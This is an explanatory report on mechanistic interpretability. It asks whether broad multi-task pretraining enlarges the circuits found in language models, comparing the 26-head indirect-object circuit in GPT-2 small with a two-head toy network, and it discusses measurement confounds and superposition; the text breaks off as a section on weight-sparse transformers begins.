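# Does multi-task pretraining make the circuits of large language models more complex than task-constrained training would?

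## What is being compared and how circuit size is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The text mixes grammar, arithmetic, translation, gossip and computer code, and the model has to handle all of it with one set of weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms such networks have learned. Researchers usually study one narrow task at a time and look for a *circuit*, the subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on that task.

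In ordinary pretrained models, these circuits tend to be large. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) notes that standard searches often return hundreds of connections for one simple behaviour, too many to check exhaustively. One explanation is that a pretrained network has to fit thousands of skills into the same parts, which adds to the size and complexity of the circuit for each skill. A network trained on one task alone would then need a smaller, cleaner circuit for that task.

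Testing whether multi-task pretraining makes circuits more complex requires training one network on many tasks and another on a restricted set, then comparing the size of their circuits. Researchers measure circuit size by counting different things, and the two networks usually differ in more than the number of tasks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer then adds to it. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the residual stream. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately.

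Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting representation and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of all the heads in layer $k$. Because the terms add up, a researcher can remove or replace one and run the rest of the network as before. Every layer reads the running total, so any component can in principle feed any later one, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the one the field usually studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

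### One loss, many tasks

Next-token prediction looks like a single task. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, calls it "massively multi-task learning", and the examples make the point well enough. Finishing "The capital of Denmark is" takes world knowledge, finishing "3 + 8 + 4 =" takes arithmetic, and a great many other predictions are odd little jobs such as guessing whether a comma comes next. On this picture the loss, the number that training pushes down, is a weighted average over an enormous list of tasks:

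$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

with every weight $w_i$ tiny. Nothing in the formula rewards a separate mechanism for each task, or a small one.

The formula simplifies how tasks occur in real text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models (2023)* models each piece of text as requiring several skills, drawn at random from an underlying set. Working out what a pronoun refers to, for instance, may take any amount of knowledge about the situation the sentence describes. So nobody can determine from a natural corpus how many tasks it contains, which makes it harder to study what happens when that number increases.

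In task-constrained training, a network starts from random weights and trains on one narrowly defined task. One such task is indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A network trained only to predict the final name in such sentences never has to learn what a store is, and it can treat the names as arbitrary symbols. Fine-tuning and pruning a pretrained network are different because they start with weights that broad training has already shaped.

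### Finding a circuit and testing it

Researchers represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph. To test whether a part belongs in the circuit, they use *ablation*, which means removing the part's contribution, or replacing it with an average, and seeing what the network then does worse.

Results depend on what replaces a component's contribution. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied IOI in GPT-2 small and found that setting contributions to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a kind of constant. So they used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. Many later studies instead insert the component's value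 on a corrupted version of the prompt that has a different right answer.

Pruning uses ablation to search for a circuit. The researcher collects prompts for the task, scores every connection by how much ablating it would hurt performance, and removes the weakest connections until the remainder no longer performs the task. Barez and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and discarding those that change the result by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for each connection it tests. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to switch off.

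*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56. Ablating everything outside their circuit lowers this by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a network contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the job, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but includes just half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added two tests. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same components are knocked out of both. Minimality requires every component in the circuit to make a difference under at least one such knockout. In their own data, a simpler circuit that left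 out at least ten of their 26 heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but random knockouts showed that it was incomplete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

The circuits in this report are parts of particular trained networks, and two networks can compute the same function with circuits of very different sizes. In theoretical computer science, circuit complexity is instead a property of the function itself, defined as the size or depth of the smallest circuit of logic gates that computes it.

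### What counts as size

*Circuit size* is the number of components or connections in a circuit. The number means little until one knows the unit and the accuracy required. Senthil Kumar writes the problem as a minimisation, which (leaving aside the retraining that is the paper's real subject) looks like this:

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}(z) \ \ge\ \mathrm{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05$$

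Each entry of $z$ is 1 if the corresponding connection is kept and 0 if it is removed, so $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of connections kept.

A made-up example shows how much the comparison depends on the two choices. Two networks perform the same task. The narrow network was trained only on that task. It uses three heads in successive layers, and each head reads from the input and every earlier head and writes to the output. That makes nine connections, and removing any of them pushes accuracy below 90%. The broad network also learned many other things, and it has two routes for this task. One route, with two heads in sequence and three connections, gets 92% of the prompts right. The other, a separate chain of three heads with four connections, handles nearly all the rest.

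| Accuracy required | Narrow network | Broad network |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 heads, 9 connections | 5 heads, 7 connections |
| 90% | 3 heads, 9 connections | 2 heads, 3 connections |

At 99%, the broad network's circuit has more heads but fewer connections than the other network's. At 90%, it has fewer of both. Which circuit counts as larger therefore depends on the threshold and on what is counted, even though the networks are the same. One remedy is to report a curve instead of a single number, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability (2024)* does when it plots the loss of performance against the number of connections.

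The same problem can arise in real graphs, because papers define nodes and connections differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the nodes of a circuit were originally features, meaning human-interpretable properties of the input, and that later work extended the term to the outputs of whole components. Totals differ even among component graphs. Senthil Kumar gives all the heads in a layer one shared input and gets 2,041 possible connections in GPT-2 small: 870 into attention, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives each head three separate inputs and gets 32,491 for the same model. Both counts treat an entire MLP layer as a single node, however much computation happens inside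 it. Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads leaves out the MLP layers, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

Which connections belong in the circuit also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer was not in doubt. At each position, the program computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries nothing the program uses except the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection can be removed. Setting the value to zero loses the position, so the connection has to stay. The two ablations thus give different correct circuits for the same weights and prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that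 an optimal circuit is undefined until one has specified the ablation.

Measured circuit size also depends on the quality of the search. Senthil Kumar ran several methods on the same unmodified models with the same accuracy tolerance. Plain edge attribution patching returned circuits about 2.3 times as large, on average, as a refined version that averages the gradient along a path. A reported size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Among 19 circuits small enough to test every subset, 11 had no smaller faithful subset; in the worst of the others, the search had kept 12 connections where 3 were enough. Senthil Kumar had deliberately shrunk all 19 circuits by retraining. An ordinary circuit of 400 connections has $2^{400}$ subsets, which is too many to test.

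### Larger, more entangled, or different

The claim that broad training makes circuits more complex could mean that the circuits are larger, that they are more entangled, or that they compute a different algorithm. The evidence for each is different, and the three are easy to confuse.

The claim that pretrained circuits are larger is about counts, so all the caveats above apply. It is the easiest claim to test, but also the most sensitive to the choice of method.

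*Entanglement* is the use of the same components for different functions, so that changing one function disturbs another. *Modularity* is the degree to which different functions depend on different components. Measuring either requires ablating the circuit for one task and testing the network on others, which counting components cannot replace. A circuit of three heads is small but highly entangled if those heads also serve twenty other tasks, while a circuit of sixty heads is large but fully modular if they do nothing else. A single-task network has no other tasks to disturb, so it counts as unentangled by default. Comparing entanglement is therefore meaningful only when both networks perform several functions, or when the one task divides into parts.

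A network's algorithm depends on what its parts do. On IOI, one network might eliminate whichever name occurs twice and output the remaining one. Another might work out whether the repeated name came first or second and output the name in the other position. The two networks could be the same size and give identical answers on every ordinary prompt, so a researcher would have to look inside them or find inputs on which the rules disagree to tell them apart. A network could also, in principle, run four redundant copies of one simple algorithm, and counting its parts would make the algorithm look complicated.

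Theory supports two opposed predictions about how multi-task training affects circuit complexity. One is that tasks compete for a limited number of heads and dimensions, so the network packs unrelated functions into the same parts, even to the point of superposition (representing more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap), and each circuit needs extra machinery to cope with the interference. The other is that tasks constrain one another, so training favours clean, reusable parts that serve many tasks over tricks that help with only one. Researchers who study multi-task learning recognise both effects, which they call negative and positive transfer. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) found signs of positive transfer in LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. They studied nine grammatical contexts that license words like "ever"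 and "any", such as negation, questions and adverbs like "hardly". The rarer a context was in the training text, the fewer examples of it the network needed (the correlation between frequency and examples needed was 0.89). But this result is about learning speed, and a skill that a network learns faster with help from related skills could have a smaller circuit, a larger one, or one that it shares with those skills.

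### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment would vary only the number of training tasks. Researchers would train many networks with the same architecture, some on the target task alone and others on the target plus one, three or thirty more tasks, with several random starts for each. All the networks would see the same target examples and reach the same accuracy on them. Researchers would then run the same discovery method on every network, with one kind of ablation and one tolerance, and plot circuit size against the number of tasks. Measuring entanglement and identifying the algorithm would require separate tests on the same networks. Even this design could not completely isolate the effect of task count, because adding tasks means either more training in total or fewer target examples per step.

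Weber and colleagues built something close to it for their second experiment. They made nine versions of a Wikipedia corpus, each keeping only one of the nine contexts, and replaced the others with neutral sentences of the same length. The architecture and the amount of text stayed the same. However, they compared learning curves rather than circuits, and every version still contained the rest of English.

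Comparisons between a pretrained language model and a network that trained on one task usually change several other things:

- **Model size.** A network with four heads cannot have a circuit of 26. Reporting the fraction of connections that the circuit keeps, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* does, only moves the difficulty. A circuit of 400 connections is about 20% of Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small and less than 1% of the graph of Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model with 43,993.
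- **Input variety.** Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates. A network that trains on 15 templates can exploit where the names fall in each of them, and GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary text, had no such shortcut. Testing a broad network on a narrow slice may also make it look wasteful. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues remark that redundancy is likelier when one analyses only part of a model's training distribution; presumably some heads that look like duplicates on IOI do different work elsewhere.
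- **Architecture.** Small networks for single tasks often have fewer layers, and some have no MLP layers at all. A five-step chain of heads does not fit into two layers, whatever the training data.
- **Training length and recipe.** GPT-2 small has spare heads that take over the IOI task when the main ones are out of action. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training. If they are right, the spare heads would enlarge the circuit for a reason that has nothing to do with the number of tasks.
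- **Discovery method.** It is tempting to take the pretrained circuit from one paper and the single-task circuit from another. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition (2024)* found that circuits worked out by hand were more faithful than automatically discovered ones of equal size. And on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the weights untouched, Senthil Kumar's automatic search returned 61 heads where Wang and colleagues had named 26. It found 25 of theirs and added 36 more.

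## Identifying the indirect object: 26 attention heads or two

Wang and colleagues traced indirect object identification to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a network with only two heads that gets every prompt right. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks may have made the pretrained circuit more complicated than it needs to be. That could be true, but the two head counts measure different things, and the networks saw very different inputs.

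### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues describe a three-step rule that is enough to complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The steps are to find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They argue that GPT-2 small's heads carry out this rule. To find those heads, they worked backwards from the output with a technique called *path patching*. They replaced what one head contributes along one route with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names, then ran the rest of the network. They took a sharp fall in the logit difference as evidence that the route mattered.

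At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information in two steps. First, a previous token head at "and", the word after the first "John", records that "John" came just before. An induction head at the second "John" then uses that record to attend to "and". Either way, the residual stream at the second "John" carries the information that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

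The network makes its prediction at the last word, "to", so the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information there. They place about half their attention on the second "John" and pass the result to the name mover heads, which copy to the output whichever name they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attend less to "John" and put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, so the network predicts "Mary".

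Wang and colleagues also checked whether the signal identifies the name "John" or its position in the sentence. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position information was wrong. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply mostly position information and only a little information about the name itself.

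| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Find the earlier occurrence of a repeated name |
| Induction | 4 | Find it by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
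| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are out of action |

Ten of the 26 heads are not part of the three-step rule. Two of them, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits its loss when it is wrong. They found the other eight, the backup heads, when they knocked out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by just 5% because the backup heads had taken over. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

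So 16 heads do the ordinary work. The simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline has 13, several of which are near-copies of one another. The rule needs three successive steps: detect the repeated name, signal not to copy it, and copy the other name. Most of the heads beyond three are duplicates, backups or the two heads that work in reverse, although Wang and colleagues do not claim that three heads would be enough in GPT-2 small. If pretraining made this circuit larger, it seems to have done so mainly by adding copies, and less by complicating the rule.

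The count of 26 is also approximate. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at once, the circuit and the full model responded similarly. They then ran a greedy search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference between the two. It found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, which is 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit misses something substantial. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, but the weakest had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference, and a slightly stricter cut-off would have given a smaller circuit.

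The choice of prompts also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families, so a circuit that covers 15 templates may be larger than the circuit for any single sentence. The paper's own experiments tested a simpler copying task in five models. Repeated searches on the same model returned different sets of connections that did the same computation, so even a careful count depends partly on which set the search happens to find.

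### A network with two heads

Adhikari reduced the task to sequences of six tokens: a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, a second marker, and the answer. Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so there are 60 possible sequences. The networks have an eight-dimensional residual stream, no MLP layers and no normalisation. They predict the answer at the second marker.

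A network with a single head fails. It gives each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. Adhikari's explanation is that one head cannot both detect the right name and copy it. A short argument makes this more precise, at least for a head that simply copies names. Call the three names in the prompt $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, and the attention that the marker pays to them $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The head's score for a name $x$ is then

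$$\text{score}(x) = w \sum_{i\,:\,n_i = x} a_i$$

$w$ must be positive, because a negative $w$ would score every name in the prompt below the absent names. When $n_3$ repeats the second name, the first name scores higher only if $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$. When $n_3$ repeats the first name, the second scores higher only if $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$. In a one-layer network, the ratio of $a_1$ to $a_2$ depends only on the first two names and their positions, not on $n_3$, so no setting satisfies both conditions. The head does best by ignoring the third name and leaving the other two tied, which is roughly what the trained head does.

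A network with two heads reaches 100%. Each head is half as wide, so the network gains a second attention pattern without gaining weights. Adhikari calls the resulting circuit additive and contrastive because one head raises the scores of both names and the other separates them. The following made-up numbers show how this works for a prompt in which John is the repeated name.

| Token | First head | Second head | Total |
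|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +6 | +2 | 8 |
| John | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Each of the six other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first head alone, Mary and John would each get a probability of 49.6%. With the second alone, Mary would get about 55%, because six irrelevant tokens have scores close to Mary's. Adding the two heads' outputs gives Mary 99.8%. The two roles are less cleanly separated in the trained network. Adhikari found that the second head's output lies closest to the difference between the right name and the wrong one, but also has a component along their sum.

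The heads manage this largely by position. The first splits its attention almost evenly between the first two names, and an analysis of its weights shows that it copies what it attends to. The second puts about half its attention on the third name. Adhikari then gave all six names the same averaged embedding, so that only their positions distinguished them. The first head still attended to the first two slots and the second mainly to the third. A very simple rule would produce the right answers from such patterns (each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not):

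$$\text{score}(x) = [x = n_1] + [x = n_2] - [x = n_3]$$

The repeated name gets 1 − 1 = 0, the other name gets 1, and absent names get 0. The name to discard is always in the third slot, so no component has to identify the repeat. GPT-2 small has no such slot, and about half the classes of heads in its circuit find the repeat and pass on its location.

Adhikari credits the second head with a more sophisticated computation. Its attention, averaged over each of the two templates, falls on the third name and the correct earlier name, which suggests that the head determines which earlier name to attend to. But for any given pair of names in the first two slots, the head cannot favour the first under one template and the second under the other, for the reason given above. The third name can only draw attention away from both, since the weights sum to one.

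That shared budget is still useful. Adhikari compares the result to Buck Shlegeris's argument in the 2023 post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". A model made only of such rules adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. If the rules ignore position, the model cannot solve IOI, because a bonus for each appearance ranks the repeated name highest, and a penalty ranks an absent name highest. A one-layer transformer can do more than add up these separate contributions.

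One of Adhikari's variants shows that, at least in this setting, the simple circuit depends on positional information. A network trained without positional embeddings reached about 70% accuracy and gave the right name a probability of about 67%. The marker in such a network has no information about the order of the names, so the 60 sequences reduce to 30 unordered collections, and 70% amounts to 21 of them. That is well short of 100% but better than guessing between the two names, presumably because the network exploits differences between particular names in how they compete for attention.

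### Two heads in sequence

Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each. Its second layer depends on the first, although the network could have reproduced the side-by-side solution by having each layer write to its own part of the residual stream. In the first layer, attention at the third name changes with the template, and the second layer reads the result from that position. This is a little closer to GPT-2 small, where some heads gather information at the repeated name and later heads fetch it. The task and data were the same, so changing the arrangement of the heads was enough to produce a different algorithm.

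To see how the layers interact, Adhikari removed the first layer's output from each of the second head's three inputs in turn. An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current position, with *keys* from the positions it can attend to, and moves *values* from the positions whose keys match. Removing the output from the query lowered accuracy by about 100%, from the value by 93% and from the key by 27%, leaving roughly 0, 4 and 44 of the 60 sequences correct.

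The two abstracts describe this result differently. The abstract of the 2025 preprint attributes the two-layer solution to "query-value interactions", which matches the two largest drops. In the abstract of the version for a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Adhikari (2026) writes that the layers compose "primarily through query-key interactions", which pairs the largest drop with the smallest. The earlier wording fits better, though not perfectly, because the key also matters for about a quarter of the sequences.

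The drops are hard to interpret. Guessing between the two names in the prompt would get about 30 sequences right, so scores of 0 and 4 mean that the intervention caused systematic errors in the second head as well as withholding information from it. Subtracting a layer's whole output also removes any constant part that the next layer relies on. Wang and colleagues used averages instead of zeros to avoid this problem.

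### Whether the number of tasks explains the gap

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models "may be overly complex due to multi-task pressures". The experiments do not test this, because Adhikari trained no network on more than one task. The evidence is a comparison with Wang and colleagues' circuit, and several other factors could explain the difference.

The counts of two and 26 heads measure different things. Adhikari found that one head fails and two succeed, so two is the number of heads this task requires in a one-layer network. Wang and colleagues counted how many heads a network uses when it has 144 available. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for leaving heads idle, so a 144-head network might spread even the six-token task over dozens of them, even if it were trained on nothing else. Adhikari also did not search for a circuit inside the small network, but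 counted the whole network as the circuit.

The 100% accuracy is also weak evidence that the network can generalize, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences and the network was never tested on a new one. A lookup table would score 100% too. The attention patterns and the weight analysis do suggest something more systematic than a lookup table, but Adhikari could easily have tested this directly by leaving one pair of names out of training and checking whether the network still handled it.

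Input variety is probably the most serious confound. GPT-2 small has to find the relevant names among arbitrary words, at arbitrary distances, in sentences that may contain other people. Adhikari's network has three slots for names and always discards the third. Among the paper's limitations, Adhikari acknowledges that it leaves open how the circuit would behave with longer sequences, several clauses or changing syntax, and at what degree of complexity the two heads would have to be replaced by the multi-step mechanism in GPT-2 small.

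The models also differ in architecture, since GPT-2 small has MLP layers, which the count of 26 leaves out, and the two-head network has none. Some of the 26 heads also take part in other tasks, so counting them all toward IOI overstates how much capacity IOI uses.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the larger circuit exists to handle varied input, it should also handle prompts that break the three-step rule. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their first variant inserts "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and dropping every repeated name leaves no name to output. Their second variant mentions Mary three times and John twice.

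The full model still ranks "Mary" above the wrong name about 89% of the time on the first variant. Its average logit difference falls from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 on the first variant and 1.23 on the second. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts and found a larger effect, with the wrong name ranked higher 23% of the time, so the wording of the inserted sentence evidently matters.

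When Nainani and colleagues ran the 26-head circuit on its own, it did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 3.17 on the prompts with three Marys. This is an artefact of the test, not evidence that the circuit is flexible. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. Only "John" was repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes a route to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". On the new prompts, the averaging therefore removes the competing signal from the repeated "Mary". This leaves only "John" marked as repeated, so the circuit is almost certain to suppress the right name.

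Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts. They found all 26 heads again, in the same roles, and no new ones. The number of connections rose from 110 for ordinary prompts to 120 when Mary occurs twice and 130 when Mary occurs three times. They count connections separately for each word position, so these totals are not comparable with the ones in the previous section. With the extra connections, the circuit reproduced about 77% of the full model's logit difference on both variants. GPT-2 small thus handles the new prompts with the same heads it uses for ordinary ones, and the heads that detect one repeated name also detect the other.

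When both names are repeated, the model's logit difference is about 2.8 if Mary comes first in the prompt and 1.2 if John does. Nainani and colleagues traced part of this gap to a previous token head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first. So some of the model's success here comes from a bias that happens to help on half the prompts.

These prompts do not show that the additional heads provide this robustness, because the two-head network's rule, suitably extended, would answer all of them correctly. In each prompt, the last name before the blank is still the giver, and discarding it leaves Mary. The rule would fail on a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John, who had driven Mary there, gave a drink to", where the last name is Mary, the correct answer. Neither study includes prompts of this kind, which would better test whether GPT-2 small's search for repeated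 names gives it an advantage over a fixed slot.

### A report that GPT-2 small cannot do the task

All of this assumes that GPT-2 small can do IOI. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that it cannot. In Xu's test, the right name was the model's top prediction on only 13% of prompts, and the model rated it more likely than the wrong name on 57%, not much better than chance. Wang and colleagues had reported that the model rated the right name more likely 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts.

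The choice of metric explains little. It could account for the gap between 13% and 99.3%, because being the top prediction among all tokens is a harder standard than beating one other name, but 57% and 99.3% are the same kind of measurement. The prompts don't seem to be the cause either. Xu's 500 prompts used 42 names and a single template that matches the standard example almost word for word. Nainani and colleagues wrote their own set of 200 ordinary prompts and got a logit difference of 3.48, close to Wang and colleagues' 3.56.

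A more likely explanation is that Xu tested a different network. Xu labels the model "GPT-2 124M" and does not say where the weights came from. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the model with that label has GPT-2 small's architecture but was trained on the FineWeb-10B dataset with nanoGPT, an open-source training program. If the IOI test used the same weights, the result is not evidence about OpenAI's model. It would show that two networks with the same architecture, both trained on broad text, can differ in whether they learn IOI at all. That would be a concern for any study that treats "broad pretraining" as a single condition.

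The rest of Xu's study, which bears more directly on the 26 heads, used three larger models with about a billion active parameters each. All three prefer the right name on at least 99.6% of prompts. In each model, Xu grouped heads by the kind of attention they pay, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. Removing the previous token heads from Pythia 1B cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. The S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B (32 points), and the name movers mattered most in OLMoE 1B-7B (18 points). Removing the same previous token heads from Pythia had no effect on a task about comparing years, so the damage was not general.

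These differences are less certain than they appear, and may be smaller. Removing Pythia's name movers slightly improved its accuracy, and Xu concludes that they reflect the answer without causing it. Yet in GPT-2 small, knocking out every name mover reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A small effect from removing a group of heads is therefore weak evidence that the network was not using them. There is a hint of this in Xu's own data, where removing the name movers together with the S-inhibition heads made Pythia favour the wrong name.

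By contrast, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that within one family of models, the algorithm for IOI often stays the same as training proceeds and models grow, even while individual heads change roles. The two findings are compatible if the training recipe shapes the algorithm, because Xu's three models differ in architecture, training text or both. All three had broad pretraining, so broad training does not seem to determine which heads perform the task, whatever its effect on circuit size.

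### The control run

The most useful missing experiment would train a network with GPT-2 small's architecture from random weights on IOI alone, then search it and GPT-2 small for circuits under identical conditions. The training sentences should be about as varied as those in ordinary text, with thousands of names, many lengths, intervening clauses, and sometimes both names repeated. The loss should apply only to the final name, because a loss on every word would teach the network English and reintroduce all the other tasks.

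If the IOI-only network also had a circuit of roughly 26 heads, training on many tasks would not be needed to explain the size of the circuit in GPT-2 small. A much smaller circuit would be the first real evidence for Adhikari's suggestion. If the circuit were large, training the same 144 heads on Adhikari's 60 sequences could separate the effect of input variety from that of network size. A large circuit in that run would suggest that the circuit is large because the network has many heads.

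If Wang and colleagues are right that dropout produced the eight backup heads among the 26, the networks being compared need the same dropout rate. Otherwise, those eight could appear or vanish for that reason alone. Each condition also needs several random starts. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained one small model six times on the same data, which included a task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task, but each used a different set of heads.

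## Broad pretraining with few connections: weight-sparse transformers

Adhikari's suggestion needs a mechanism by which learning a thousand other tasks would enlarge the circuit for this one. The usual candidate is superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions. If the resulting overlap enlarges circuits, then discouraging it should shrink them, even when the training data stay as broad as before. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran roughly that experiment in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training language models in which most weights are zero.

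### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The input $x$ gives the strength of each feature. The network compresses it to $h = Wx$, which has fewer numbers, and reconstructs it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W x + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. Two features with perpendicular directions do not disturb each other, but two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions.

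With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the trained network arranges their directions in two dimensions like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°. To see the interference, take directions of length 1, leave out the bias $b$, and switch on the first feature alone at strength 1. The five readings before the ReLU are

$$1,\quad \cos 72^\circ = 0.31,\quad \cos 144^\circ = -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

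The ReLU removes the two negative readings, which leaves an error of 0.31 on each neighbour, for a total squared error of 0.19. The trained network reduces this error further with a slightly negative bias.

The errors can be larger when two features are active. If the first and third are on together, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.19. The second feature, which lies between them, is off, but it gets 0.31 from each and reads 0.62, higher than either active feature.

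The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three. The following expected squared errors assume that an active feature always has strength 1:

| How often each feature is active | Pentagon | Two dedicated dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.75 |

At 5%, about nine in ten of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one, so the combinations that cause errors are rare and the pentagon does better. At 50%, four inputs in five contain at least two features. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. When features were common, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, and overlap appeared as features became rarer. The overlap also depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

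### From many tasks to larger circuits

Getting from the pentagon to the claim about circuits takes several steps, and only some have direct support.

1. *Broad text contains more features than a network has dimensions, and most of them are rare.* This is an assumption, though a very plausible one. Any given surname or Python keyword is absent from most text, but nobody has a count of the features.
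2. *Training stores rare features in overlapping directions.* Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks, and they caution that it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.
3. *Overlapping features interfere.* This follows from the geometry.
4. *Coping with the interference takes additional components, so the circuit for each task grows.* This is an assumption. In the toy network, the ReLU and the bias filter out much of the noise without any additional parts.
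5. *A network trained on one task would have no overlap.* This is also an assumption, and it is not true in general. The toy network has just one task, reconstructing its input, and its features overlap anyway. The pressure comes from the number of features relative to the number of dimensions, and a single task such as IOI with thousands of names can have plenty of features.

There is now some evidence for overlap in a language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Most neurons they examined had one recognisable role, such as responding to loud noises. They then trained a dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because the dense layer was learning the same function,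 compression produced the mixing without any change in the breadth of the data. This result helps with the second step but not with the fourth.

### Training with most weights at zero

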